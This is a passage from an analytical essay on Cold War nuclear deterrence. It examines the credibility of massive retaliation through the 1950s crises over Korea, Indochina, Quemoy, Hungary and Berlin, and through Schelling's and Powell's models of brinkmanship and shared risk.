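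She found both kinds of reasoning in the Korean case. The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw few useful targets and thought the stockpile was too small to risk in Asia when Europe might need it, which is close to a lack of capability. But Paul Nitze, who ran policy planning at the State Department, found nuclear weapons "offensive to all morality". Dean Rusk, then the assistant secretary for the Far East, said that destroying Chinese cities would have left the United States with "the mark of Cain for generations".

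Some of this moral evidence comes from long after the war. Rusk was speaking in an interview published in 1989. The taboo was much stronger by then and may have changed how he remembered events. Nitze's remark is better evidence for the period because he made it in a letter of July 1954, six months after Dulles's speech. General Matthew Ridgway later called nuclear use in anything short of retaliation or national survival "the ultimate in immorality", but in April 1951 he received authority to launch an atomic strike if China mounted a major air attack from outside Korea.

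Tannenwald says that the norm was only beginning to emerge during the Korean War and worked mostly as a political constraint. High enough stakes could therefore outweigh it in the early 1950s, so it belongs in c. A leader who thinks nuclear use is always wrong is a different case, because no value of V would change his mind.

### Survey experiments on the taboo

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) reports a survey experiment that tested the taboo against using nuclear weapons on the American public by asking different groups about different versions of a scenario. Respondents showed only a weak aversion to using the weapons, and their answers depended largely on how useful the weapons would be militarily.

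Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, gave Americans a choice similar to Truman's in 1945. In the scenario, as described in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Iran has started a war that has killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president can invade, which would probably lose 20,000 more American troops, or try to end the war with an air strike. Some respondents read that a nuclear strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, just over 59 percent would support the president's decision to strike in either case. Fewer people chose the strike themselves, but Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports that almost half preferred it even with 2 million deaths.

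*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) used a variant of this scenario to test how much the answer depends on what Americans stand to lose. The 2,957 participants read about a ground war that the United States expected to win anyway. The projected American deaths from continuing it ranged from 100 to 40,000, and one version gave no number. Support for a nuclear strike rose with the projected deaths, as the inequality predicts if saving troops is part of V. But a strike that would kill 2 million Iranians had significant support even when only 100 Americans would die.

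The participants later saw the two nuclear strikes alongside the ground war. The study found that people appalled by a strike that kills thousands of civilians may come to accept it as a lesser evil when the alternative strike would kill millions. If presidents think the same way, c depends partly on which options their advisers present.

In another survey of 1,500 Americans, reported by UMass Amherst, however, 83 percent said that another nuclear strike on a populated civilian area should never be legal. People may sincerely believe this in general but abandon it when they have to weigh it against American soldiers' lives. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticize the earlier experiments for using fictitious scenarios without real political stakes, and approving a nuclear strike in an online survey is certainly easier than ordering one.

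The experiments also provide little evidence about retaliation. In most versions of the 2026 study, the strike would reduce American military deaths to zero, so participants did not have to weigh the loss of their own cities. The results suggest that American voters would not have added much to c, at least in a war that was already killing American troops. This is compatible with Tannenwald's account if presidents worried more about foreign opinion and their own scruples than about voters, which is roughly what NSC 68 would have led them to expect.

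### Anger, reputation and commitment

The main objection to the inequality is that leaders may not add up the losses before they act. They may retaliate out of anger, to protect the country's reputation, or because they have already committed themselves.

Some evidence suggests that anger contributes to support for nuclear strikes. In one version of the 2017 experiment, more than 40 percent of respondents were willing to kill 100,000 Iranians rather than let Ayatollah Khamenei remain as a spiritual leader. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* attributes this to a desire for vengeance, since the strike was not necessary to end the war. The 2026 study measured eight attitudes it associates with punitiveness, including support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Each predicted support for using nuclear weapons.

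Anger can be added to the left side of the inequality as the value a leader places on hurting the attacker. In the illustrative example with p = 0.01, V is 5 and the right side is 12, so anger would have to exceed 7 for the threat to be credible. An attack that killed thousands of Americans might provoke that much anger, but the shelling of a small island probably would not. Anger could also make Soviet leaders more likely to retaliate for an American strike, even if retaliating would bring more destruction on their own country. That would raise p, so it isn't clear that anger makes the threat more credible overall.

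Reputation raises V, because a country that yields may find it harder to make its next threat believable. That loss of credibility could easily matter more than the place under attack. But reputation can also raise c. The Joint Chiefs feared that if atomic weapons proved indecisive in Korea, they would deter less elsewhere. In the Cuban crisis, according to Michaels, Kennedy rejected an air strike without warning largely because it would damage the country's standing. One of his officials had said that such a strike would alienate much of the civilized world.

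A prior commitment also raises V, since breaking a public promise is embarrassing and may alarm allies. If the commitment leaves nobody free to call off the response, the inequality applies when the government decides whether to bind itself, rather than at the moment of attack. In making that decision, the government must allow for the chance that an accident or a false alarm will set off the response. Thomas Schelling proposed avoiding the condition by threatening a risk of disaster instead of a deliberate decision to retaliate.

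Because of these motives, a threat can keep some credibility even when carrying it out would not be worthwhile. By the arithmetic behind Kaplan's argument, even a 2 percent chance that an American president would retaliate in anger would deter an attacker who stood to lose 99 times what he could gain.

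## What the crises of the 1950s showed

To judge whether communist leaders gave the threat even a 2 percent chance of being carried out, we have to look at what they did and, where archives have opened, at what they told one another in private. Most of the evidence comes from six confrontations between 1953 and 1961. For each one, it helps to ask what the communist side challenged, what the United States threatened and then did, and whether evidence from the communist side suggests that the threat made a difference. The Chinese evidence is the fullest, although much of it consists of memoirs and of documents that the Chinese government chose to release.

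### The Korean armistice, 1953

When Eisenhower took office, the armistice talks had stalled over prisoners of war. China wanted all its captured soldiers back, and the United States refused to return those who did not want to go. Eisenhower was attempting compellence, because he needed China to drop this demand and stop fighting. Dulles did not announce the doctrine until months later, but he still offered the armistice as evidence that it worked.

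The State Department's Office of the Historian reports that in 1953 the National Security Council accepted contingency plans that included atomic war as an option. That May, Dulles told Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, that the United States would probably fight harder and over a wider area if the armistice talks failed. He expected Nehru to tell Beijing, but Nehru later denied doing so. Not all American commanders were convinced that the bomb would help. In one Council discussion published by the Office, General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any of the airfields under consideration would make a useful atomic target.

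Barnes notes in *Ending the Korean War* that the administration claimed after the war, while promoting massive retaliation, that its atomic threats had brought the armistice. Historians such as David Rees, Edward Keefer and Edward Friedman accepted this account and praised Eisenhower for being willing to consider atomic war. Rosemary Foot and other later historians have doubted it, largely because of the timing. Stalin died on March 5, 1953. On March 30, Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, proposed that prisoners who refused to go home be sent to a neutral country, which gave up most of what China had been holding out for. Dulles did not speak to Nehru until seven weeks later.

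*China versus the United States*, a study of Chinese decisions in Korea and the Taiwan Strait, also attributes the end of the Korean War partly to Stalin's successors, who wanted to end it. Chinese leaders feared the bomb, but they had feared it under Truman too. In February 1952, Mao Zedong and Zhou approved a plan to send nuclear specialists to Korea to prepare the troops for a possible attack. Military leaders in Beijing expected world opinion and possible Soviet retaliation to keep the Americans from using nuclear weapons on a large scale. Near the end of the war, Zhou remarked that Eisenhower had "fired empty cannons to scare people" and that America's allies would not accept a wider war.

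The threat may have hurried the last concessions, which came in June. It is a poor explanation for the main one.

### Dien Bien Phu, 1954

In March 1954, two months after Dulles's speech, the Viet Minh besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, a remote valley in northwestern Vietnam. China supplied artillery and advisers but did not send in its army, the step Dulles had warned against. At the end of March, Dulles called for "united action" to stop the communists in Southeast Asia, without explaining what that would involve.

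Admiral Radford favored an air strike to relieve the garrison, and some Pentagon planners studied using a few small atomic bombs. Eisenhower would not act without Congress and the allies, and the British refused to join. The garrison surrendered on May 7.

If massive retaliation was meant to stop communist gains, it failed in Indochina within four months. The Chinese army did stay out, as Dulles wanted, but it's not clear that China ever meant to send troops. Fear of the United States probably did limit what the communists gained in the settlement. In July, Zhou urged the Viet Minh leader, Ho Chi Minh, to accept a divided country because asking for more might bring the Americans in. But Zhou was thinking of the Korean War, which the Americans had entered with an army, so his advice is at least as good evidence for Kaufmann's kind of deterrence as for Dulles's.

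### The Taiwan Strait, 1954–55

On September 3, 1954, China began shelling Quemoy, an island less than two miles from the mainland and about 140 miles from Taiwan. Mao wanted the island, but according to *China versus the United States*, he also hoped to prevent a defense treaty between the United States and the Nationalists, which he feared would permanently separate Taiwan from China. The two governments signed the treaty in December anyway.

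By then the Chinese chief of staff had ordered an attack on Yijiangshan, a small island well to the north of Taiwan, to press the Americans to leave the coastal islands out of the treaty. Chinese forces took it on January 18, 1955, killing 567 Nationalist soldiers and capturing 519. The attack was close to a textbook case of salami tactics, and it also tested the limits of the American commitment.

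The United States gave up some islands and hardened its position on others. It helped the Nationalists evacuate the Tachen Islands, which China then occupied (Office of the Historian, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957, China, Volume II*). In late January, Congress passed the Formosa Resolution, which authorized the president to use force to protect Taiwan, the neighboring Pescadores and "related positions" in friendly hands. The resolution did not name Quemoy or Matsu, island groups close to the mainland, so Eisenhower could decide later whether to fight for them.

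Alexander writes in *Atomic War Over Quemoy?* that in March Dulles told Eisenhower that the defense of Quemoy and Matsu "would require the use of atomic weapons", and that Eisenhower agreed that the United States should defend the islands. On March 16, a reporter asked the president about using small atomic weapons in a war in Asia. Eisenhower answered that he saw no reason not to use them against strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else."

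Eisenhower was also looking for a way out of the crisis. In April he sent envoys to persuade Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, to leave Quemoy and Matsu in return for an American blockade of part of the Chinese coast. Chiang refused. The historian Gordon Chang argues from American records that Eisenhower came closer to nuclear war in these weeks than the public knew. The records are consistent with a president who would have preferred to abandon the islands but might have used nuclear weapons if China had attacked them first.

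Chinese commanders took great care to avoid American forces. Mao postponed an assault in December because the US Navy was on maneuvers nearby, and he halted the attack on the Tachens when he thought the Americans might defend them. The commander of the air campaign personally told his pilots not to engage American planes. When the evacuation began, Mao ordered his forces to let it finish.

Zhou offered negotiations on April 23, about five weeks after Eisenhower's "bullet" remark. The historian Shu Guang Zhang, quoted in *China versus the United States*, concluded that China would have tried to take Quemoy, Matsu and the other islands if the nuclear threat had not worried its leaders. The study itself is more cautious, calling the timing suggestive but noting that Chinese leaders were taking American nuclear weapons into account well before the statements of 1955. China also kept its claim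 to Taiwan.

American officials did not think the danger had passed. In May 1955, Dulles warned Eisenhower in *Letter From the Secretary of State to the President* that a recent speech by Zhou might be an attempt to separate Quemoy and Matsu from Taiwan, so that China could attack the islands without giving Eisenhower grounds to invoke the treaty or the resolution. Dulles admitted that Zhou had not mentioned the islands. The resolution's vagueness allowed Eisenhower to avoid a fight over them, but it also made it easier for Beijing to argue that they were a separate matter.

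China decided in January 1955 to build its own bomb. American threats over the previous years probably contributed to the decision, though Eisenhower's comparison of atomic weapons to bullets came too late to have done so. In 1954 Mao had complained that the imperialists bullied China because it had no atomic bombs. China wanted the bomb to deter nuclear attack and resist what he called blackmail. In terms of the earlier inequality, the American threats gave China a reason to increase W, the loss from retaliation.

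### Hungary, 1956

In late October 1956, an uprising in Budapest brought in a government that promised free elections and withdrawal from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance. The Soviet army crushed the uprising in November and killed about 2,500 Hungarians. Republicans had campaigned in 1952 on the "liberation" of Eastern Europe, and American-funded radio stations had encouraged resistance there.

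The United States never threatened retaliation over Hungary. To reassure Moscow, Dulles said publicly on October 27 that Washington did not regard the countries of Eastern Europe as potential military allies. Eisenhower's government protested at the United Nations and took in refugees. NSC 162/2 had judged in 1953 that no major Soviet satellite could leave the bloc unless Moscow acquiesced or lost it in a war.

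According to notes from the Soviet leadership's meeting of October 31, Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, argued that withdrawing from Hungary would look weak and encourage the West. The notes also record a judgment that there would be no large war. That judgment was correct, and Dulles had given Soviet leaders good reason to make it.

### The Taiwan Strait, 1958

China attacked Quemoy again on August 23, 1958, with about 40,000 shells. Artillery and torpedo boats then cut off the island's supplies. The shelling lasted two months and killed or wounded nearly 2,500 Nationalists. Halperin, then an assistant professor at Harvard, reconstructed the American side in *The 1958 Taiwan Straits Crisis* (1966), a classified study for the Pentagon that drew on government files and interviews with most of the officials involved.

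Halperin thought China attacked because it saw a good chance that the United States would let Quemoy fall or make the Nationalists leave. Washington never seriously considered either, but it had not said so clearly. Its policy was to defend the islands only if the defense of Taiwan required it. Lower-level officials wanted to issue a warning in August, but only the president or Dulles could commit the country, and Dulles was on vacation for two weeks. The officials did not want to bluff, because the Chinese could keep probing until they discovered the bluff. China therefore began the shelling without hearing a clear threat, so the shelling is weak evidence that Mao disbelieved American threats.

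After the shelling began, the United States made its position much clearer. The September 4 statement in *The Communist Threat in the Taiwan Area* (Dulles and Eisenhower 1958) opened by pointing out that the Chinese communists had never controlled Taiwan, Quemoy or Matsu, and it linked Taiwan's security to the defense of Quemoy. The United States reinforced its fleet, escorted Nationalist supply ships to within three miles of Quemoy, and gave the Nationalists air-to-air missiles and heavy guns.

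The Joint Chiefs advised that American forces might have to begin with conventional weapons for political reasons, but that atomic strikes on the mainland would eventually be necessary. Dulles and the Chiefs reached much the same view on September 2. Four days later, Eisenhower authorized them to meet a major assault with conventional forces and kept the decision on nuclear weapons for himself. The Pacific command had to write a conventional supplement to its war plan. Some officers thought a large conventional operation was unrealistic.

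In an interview published by the National Security Archive (2021), Halperin recalled the Joint Chiefs telling Eisenhower that their forces could fight for only a few hours without nuclear weapons. The Nautilus Institute's *Air Operations in the Taiwan Crisis of 1958* quotes a 1962 Air Force history that also found the forces lacked the right balance for non-nuclear operations. Morgenthau had warned in 1954 that cutting conventional forces would increase the temptation to use the bomb, and by 1958 the planning seems to have confirmed his warning.

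Officials expected the communist side to reply in kind. According to the History News Network's *Risk of Nuclear War Over Taiwan in 1958 Said to Be Greater*, military leaders pressed for a nuclear first strike even though they accepted that the Soviet Union might retaliate and millions might die. Khrushchev wrote to Eisenhower on September 7 that an attack on China would be an attack on the Soviet Union. On Kaufmann's reasoning, a president should have been most reluctant to use nuclear weapons over a small challenge like the Taiwan crisis. But Eisenhower's remarks and memoranda left other officials in little doubt that he was prepared to use them.

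They could consider such a risk partly because they had come to see Quemoy as enormously important. The National Security Council eventually equated losing the island with the collapse of the American position in the Western Pacific. Halperin thought this claim was absurd in retrospect. He explained that political losses were hard to estimate, which tempted officials to assume the worst, and that the officials needed a position they could all agree on. In the earlier inequality, they had raised V until it could justify almost any c + pW.

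But they could not do this for every island. The Quemoy group also included several smaller ones, among them the uninhabited Tans. Military planners found the idea of defending these so absurd that nobody pressed for it, and Washington privately limited its commitment to Big and Little Quemoy. It did not announce the limit because it feared China would then seize the others. If China had taken one, the United States would have had to either fight for a place it thought worthless or appear to go back on its word.

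How close this came to nuclear war is uncertain. Halperin said in 2021 that only China's decision not to invade had prevented a nuclear war. But Eisenhower had insisted on using conventional weapons first, and *China versus the United States* concludes that his administration saw little benefit and many costs in early nuclear use against a limited challenge.

Mao was cautious throughout. He told colleagues on August 25 that the Nationalist garrison would be easy to handle and that the problem was the American attitude, because the treaty did not make clear whether it covered the islands. When American ships began escorting convoys, he ordered his gunners to fire only on the Nationalist ships and not to return American fire without an order. The local commander was so surprised that he asked for confirmation three times.

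China announced a ceasefire on October 6 and later shelled Quemoy on alternate days. Wu Lengxi, the editor of the *People's Daily*, recalled Mao saying that month that China had only "hand grenades", which would work against Chiang's troops but not against Americans with nuclear weapons. But Mao had also found a political reason to leave the islands in Nationalist hands. If the Nationalists gave them up, Taiwan would be more clearly separate from the mainland, which he wanted to prevent.

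Most American policymakers concluded from the crisis that nuclear threats worked. Others, including General Maxwell Taylor, the Army chief of staff, thought it had shown that the country relied too much on such threats. Dulles himself doubted that the administration could defend the islands again, given the opposition from allies and the American public.

### Berlin, 1958–61

In November 1958, less than two months after the ceasefire at Quemoy, Khrushchev demanded that the United States, Britain and France withdraw their troops from West Berlin. If they did not agree within six months, he would give East Germany control of the roads and railways into the city. American success at Quemoy had evidently not deterred him from testing the United States elsewhere.

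The Western garrison was far too small to hold Berlin against the Soviet army. In 1953 the National Security Council had listed the city among the places where an attack would mean general war, and Eisenhower did not intend to fight a large ground war there. If East German or Soviet troops blocked the access routes, he planned to test the blockade with a small force and then rely on the threat of general war.

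Khrushchev let the deadline pass in May 1959 while the foreign ministers talked. He set a new one in June 1961, when he met Kennedy in Vienna, and Kennedy responded with a conventional buildup. On August 13, East Germany began to close the border between East and West Berlin with barriers that soon became the Berlin Wall. The Western powers did not try to remove them, and in October Khrushchev dropped the second deadline.

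Western troops stayed in Berlin and kept their access to it, which is what the American threat was meant to protect. The Wall divided the city without ending that presence or access, and it stopped the flow of refugees that was ruining the East German economy. Khrushchev's behavior suggests that he wanted to avoid a war, but his aims are disputed. Marc Trachtenberg has argued that the crisis was largely about Soviet fear of a West Germany with nuclear weapons. If so, Khrushchev may have used Berlin mainly for leverage and never intended to take it by force.

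### The cases side by side

| Crisis | Challenge | American threat | American action | Evidence from the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1953 | China holds out over prisoners | Hints of a wider war | Signs an armistice | Main concession follows Stalin's death and precedes the warning through Nehru |
| Dien Bien Phu, 1954 | Viet Minh besiege the French | Warning against open Chinese intervention | Stays out | Zhou urges compromise, partly to keep the Americans out |
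| Taiwan Strait, 1954–55 | China shells Quemoy and takes small islands | Formosa Resolution and talk of atomic weapons | Helps evacuate the Tachens | Mao avoids American forces; China decides to build a bomb |
| Hungary, 1956 | Soviet army crushes an uprising | None | Protests and takes in refugees | Soviet leaders expect no large war |
| Taiwan Strait, 1958 | China shells and blockades Quemoy | Clear commitment only after the shelling starts | Escorts supply ships | Mao forbids fire on American ships |
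| Berlin, 1958–61 | Khrushchev demands that Western troops leave | General war if he cuts off access | Stays but accepts the Wall | Khrushchev lets two deadlines lapse |

### Did the doctrine fail?

Two American officers reached opposite conclusions from much the same cases. Wallace, in *The Function of Massive Retaliation in the Evolution of United States Military Strategy*, argued that the threat had little credibility from the start. He thought Indochina, Suez, Hungary and Quemoy confirmed the general belief that the United States would not answer a lesser attack with a nuclear strike. Barlow (1972), in *Massive Retaliation*, thought the crises proved that both nuclear and conventional forces had been effective. He described Eisenhower's strategy as a sophisticated mixture of diplomacy and selective response.

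Wallace treats the absence of retaliation as evidence that the threat was not credible, but a successful threat also ends without retaliation. The absence of a nuclear strike in 1958 therefore does not show whether the threat was credible. The relevant evidence is whether the challenger got what he wanted and whether fear of retaliation affected what he tried to get.

Indochina is the better of the two main examples of massive retaliation failing. The communists won there by a means the threat did not cover, but Kaufmann had predicted this. A doctrine has a serious weakness when it deters only the kinds of attack an enemy can easily do without, even if no enemy ever tests the threat.

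Hungary is weaker evidence that massive retaliation lacked credibility, because the United States had made no threat there that Soviet leaders could doubt. The uprising took place inside the Soviet bloc, where Soviet leaders had far more at stake than the United States did. Hungary does count against the rhetoric of liberating Eastern Europe and any hope that nuclear superiority would give the United States influence everywhere.

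Between Dulles's speech and the end of Eisenhower's presidency, no communist state invaded territory covered by an American defense treaty. The Nationalists kept Quemoy and Matsu, and the West kept its position in Berlin. Witteried later judged massive retaliation reasonably effective in Western Europe, where the stakes were high, and least effective in communist-controlled areas and in places where American and Soviet power did not meet directly.

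The inequality predicts this pattern, but the same pattern would appear if nuclear threats had no effect. Western Europe also had American divisions, and the Soviet Union may not have wanted to invade it.

### Why the record cannot settle it

Counting crises cannot show how many attacks the American threat deterred, because a deterred attack usually leaves no trace. Suppose that communist leaders considered 100 small attacks during the 1950s and that the threat dissuaded them from 80. Historians would find 20 attacks, none of which brought nuclear retaliation. They would find the same 20 if the leaders had considered only 20 attacks and the threat had dissuaded them from none.

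The crises are also an unrepresentative sample. A challenger who believes the threat in one place and doubts it in another will act where he doubts it, so the record contains many challenges like Yijiangshan and few like an invasion of Japan. Counting only crises therefore makes the threat look weaker than it was. It would look too strong if every year of peace counted as a success, because there may have been no planned attack to deter. Even Halperin, with access to secret American files, could say only that if China had planned more extensive action in 1958, the United States had deterred it.

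US conventional strength makes it harder to tell whether nuclear threats restrained Mao. The Chinese navy consisted mainly of small gunboats and torpedo boats, and the US Seventh Fleet could have stopped an invasion of Taiwan without nuclear weapons. *China versus the United States* argues that this can't explain all of Mao's caution, since he could have shelled or bombed American ships and chose not to. But attacking them would have risked both conventional and nuclear war with the United States, so an order to avoid them does not show which he feared.

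China sent a large army against American troops in Korea in 1950, when the United States had about 300 warheads. By 1958 the United States had more than 7,000, and Mao would not let his gunners return fire without an order. This is what we would expect if the nuclear threat had become more convincing. However, American troops were advancing toward the Chinese border in 1950, and China faced nothing as urgent in 1958. China also had less faith in Soviet support by then, and its army could enter Korea by land but had to cross the sea to reach Taiwan.

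To separate these explanations, historians would need a record of a leader who wanted to attack, believed he could win a conventional fight, and held back because of the bomb. Mao's remark about hand grenades comes closest, but he made it after he had given up on taking Quemoy, and it is known only from the recollection of a man who heard it.

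## Threats that rely on chance or vagueness

Mao could have feared a nuclear war over Quemoy even if he was sure that Eisenhower would never choose one. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea in a 1959 RAND paper and in his 1960 book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (later edition, Schelling 1980). The book suggested that the Chinese and the Russians may have felt that nobody fully understands how a small war becomes a large one. They could think the risk was too high without expecting deliberate retaliation.

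If so, a government can frighten an enemy with a war that it would never choose to start. It only has to threaten steps that make the war more likely for both sides. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Dulles relied on a different kind of uncertainty, now usually called strategic ambiguity. He left the American response unclear, on the theory that an enemy who cannot predict it will be more careful. Both ideas might get around the problem of self-deterrence, but Schelling doubted that keeping the enemy guessing was enough.

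### How a shared risk works

A false alarm, a mechanical failure, a panicking officer, or one government's misreading of another might start a war that nobody chose. Schelling thought such mistakes were more likely in a crisis, when both sides put their forces on alert and each worries that the other may strike first. A Soviet leader who started a crisis would therefore raise the risk of war even if Washington did not intend to go to war. The threat is believable because the outcome is "not altogether under the threatener's control".

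Schelling gave the example of two people in a rowboat. If one says he will drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe him. But if he rocks the boat, the other has a reason to row, because the boat might tip over even though neither of them wants it to. The danger has to be real for this to work. A government likewise can't just announce that it was 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. It has to do something that makes everyone less sure the fighting will stay limited, such as committing more troops or introducing a new weapon.

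In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling described two climbers roped together, arguing beside a crevasse. *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*, published by History News Network, retells the example. Neither climber would believe a threat to jump, but one who moves onto slippery ground might fall by accident and pull the other down. Schelling had already compared the brink of war to a slope like this one that gets steeper toward the bottom. Nobody on the slope knows exactly how great the danger is. He defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a recognizable risk of war that one does not completely control.

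The earlier inequality, V > c + pW, shows why a president might do this. He should not start a nuclear war over a small island, because the loss from retaliation (W) is so large. But he might send ships to escort supplies there, because the chance that this leads to nuclear war (p) is small. The other side faces the same small chance, and may be less willing to accept it.

On this view, troops can help to deter an attack even if they would probably lose the battle. The attacker has to consider both his losses and the chance that the fighting will grow into a general war. Schelling compared NATO's forces in Europe to a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the daily risk of general war rises as the enemy crosses more of them.

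### Why a smaller chance can make a better threat

Dulles's critics mostly objected that nobody would believe his threat. Schelling pointed out that a threat can also fail when the enemy believes it. The enemy may want the prize more than anyone realized, or may be unable to control the allies that are attacking. A country that promised certain retaliation must then start a nuclear war or go back on its word.

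The arithmetic behind Kaplan's defense of Dulles is that an attacker who would gain 1 if there is no war and lose X if there is should hold back when the chance of war, π, is greater than 1 / (1 + X). If X is 999, the threshold is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose the defender gains 1 if the attacker holds back, gets 0 by giving way, and loses Y in a war. Let P be the chance that the threat fails for some unrelated reason. On average, making the threat is worth

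(1 − P) − PπY

Let Y be 1,000 and P be 10 percent. A threat of certain war is worth 0.9 − 100 = −99.1, so the defender would do much better to make no threat. A threat of a 0.2 percent chance of war is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and 0.2 percent is still above the 0.1 percent at which the attacker should hold back. With these numbers, any chance between 0.1 and 0.9 percent is large enough to deter and small enough to be worth threatening.

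This example assumes that the defender could do nothing to deter the attackers who ignore the threat. Schelling noted that if attackers differ more gradually, a larger chance of war will deter more of them. Also, no real government could set the risk so precisely.

The size of the risk matters even more for compellence, because the danger starts before the enemy has complied. Schelling imagined a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver floors the accelerator and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The threat makes sense only if a crash is possible but unlikely in the time the hitchhiker needs to give in. If a government runs a 1 percent risk of war each week, the cumulative risk reaches nearly 10 percent after ten weeks, so it needs the enemy to give in fairly quickly.

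### Which side can hold out longer

Since both sides share the risk, it is not obvious why either should get its way. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, answered this with a formal model in which the risk of disaster rises the longer a crisis lasts, and each country decides when to back down. Each country gains w if it prevails, loses s if it backs down, or loses d if events get out of control.

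Suppose a country could prevail by running a risk r. It would gain w with probability 1 − r and lose d with probability r, so on average it would get w(1 − r) − dr. If it backed down, it would get −s. The largest risk worth running is therefore

R = (w + s) / (w + d)

Powell calls R the country's resolve. If a country only wants to keep what it already has, w is 0 and R is s / d. Such a country can accept a risk of up to 0.5 percent if it would lose 5 by yielding and 1,000 in a war. In the earlier example with the same stakes, the limit was 0.3 percent because the country also lost something by using force. The table applies the formula to other invented cases, all with w = 0.

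| Case | Loss from yielding (s) | Loss from war (d) | Largest acceptable risk (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remote island | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| The same island, when the enemy can do less damage | 5 | 200 | 2.5% |
| A rival that cares more about the island | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| A major ally | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |

On these numbers, the growth of Soviet forces could have cut American resolve over a small island from 2.5 to 0.5 percent, even if Americans cared about the island as much as before. But a country with 0.5 percent resolve can still outlast a rival with 0.2 percent. Kaufmann focused on how little the United States would lose by giving up a small place. Powell's model adds that the challenger may have little at stake too. That helps the defender against an opportunistic challenger, but not against one who cares more than the defender does, as Soviet leaders did in Hungary.

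If both sides know which has more resolve, there should be no crisis. The less resolute side would have to back down eventually, so it does better not to start one. Crises happen when each side thinks it might outlast the other. Powell compares them to an auction in which both bidders pay the lower bid, because both countries run the same risk until one quits.

A country in this position should usually quit well before it reaches its limit. In one of Powell's examples, a country has a resolve of 10 percent, and each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. It ends up running a risk of only about 1.5 percent. If it held out longer, its rival would be more likely to back down first, but a disaster would also be more likely. Powell chose these numbers for illustration, not to estimate the risk in any real crisis.

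### How much leaders control

Schelling's threats that leave something to chance can work even when leaders can back down whenever they like. In Powell's model, either country can do so, but disaster may happen first. A serious objection to Schelling is that leaders who can always stop a crisis from escalating leave nothing to chance. That objection defeats the threat only if leaders can also prevent accidents while the crisis continues.

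Leaders in the 1950s tried hard to prevent unintended escalation. In 1958 Eisenhower kept the decision on nuclear weapons for himself, and Mao told his gunners not to return American fire without an order. Schelling thought such care could reduce the risk but not remove it. A decision in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, which studies are ready, and how an officer uses delegated authority.

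Powell adds that caution does not count against the theory, since a state can hate running risks and still hate backing down more. He quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 leading officials thought nuclear war could come without either side making a cold-blooded decision to start it, accepted some risk of it, and deliberately used that risk to influence Moscow. This is good evidence that officials reasoned as Schelling described, but weaker evidence that events could have got out of hand. Powell acknowledges that Schelling offered no systematic evidence on that point, but thinks later research on accidents and nuclear command has supplied much of it.

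*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) treats brinkmanship as only one of four kinds of nuclear crisis, which differ partly in how much control leaders have over escalation. When leaders have tight control, an enemy has less reason to fear an accident.

We cannot tell from the record of the 1950s how large the risk was. Schelling observed that somebody who survives one round of Russian roulette should not conclude that the game is safe. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that each crisis carries a 1 percent risk of war, and a 50 percent chance that it carries none. After ten crises without a war, the observer should still think there is about a 47 percent chance that the risk is real. Because peaceful outcomes lower the estimate so little, a government's threats can stay credible through repeated challenges, but the theory is also very hard to refute.

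Powell's original model also leaves out military strength. He added it in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), in which a country that uses more force may be more likely to win the local fight but also makes the crisis more dangerous. At Quemoy, for example, bombing the guns on the mainland might have done more to break the blockade than escorting supply ships, but it would have been more likely to start a larger war. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* similarly models countries that are willing to fight a conventional war over a prize even though the war might become nuclear by accident.

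Some conventional threats may work without much help from chance. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed adversary by threatening to win a limited conventional success, if it has the forces to do so without escalating further than it wants. The escorts at Quemoy fit this explanation fairly well, since they helped supplies reach the island. Mao may have given up because the blockade was failing, because he feared a clash might escalate, or both.

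### Dulles at the brink

People had begun to connect Dulles with the brink of war several years before Schelling wrote about it. In January 1956, *Life* magazine published an interview with him by the journalist James Shepley. According to Time's *Uproar Over a Brink*, Shepley reported that the United States had come close to war three times in three years and that Dulles's policy of deterrence had prevented it each time. Dulles said the three occasions were over Korea, Indochina and Formosa. He called the ability "to get to the verge without getting into the war" a necessary art, and said that anyone who was afraid to go to the brink was lost.

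The Spectator (1956) reported that most people seized on this remark rather than on his account of Quemoy and Matsu. Henry Luce, the editor-in-chief of *Life*, said in a statement that the magazine was responsible for the article's substance and wording, according to *"Brink of War" Article*, a news report from that month. The Democratic Party's chairman called this embarrassed backtracking and accused the magazine of trying to glorify Dulles. Dulles said that he stood by the substance of his statements.

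The interview described American threats as more definite than they seem to have been at the time. In Shepley's account of Korea, Dulles warned China through Nehru that the United States was prepared to attack bases in Manchuria with atomic weapons. The State Department recorded a vaguer warning, and Nehru denied passing on even that. If the threat became specific only in the retelling, Chinese leaders could not have been reacting to the specific version in 1953.

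Dulles also understood the brink differently from Schelling. He saw going to the brink as a test of skill and nerve, and stressed that Eisenhower had made the ultimate decision each time. That suggests a cliff with a firm edge, where a steady person can look down and then step back. Schelling thought an enemy has little to fear from someone standing at such an edge, because the enemy can guess that the person will not jump. If Soviet leaders believed Dulles could reliably go to the brink without starting a war, they had less reason to be frightened when he went there.

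### Keeping the enemy guessing

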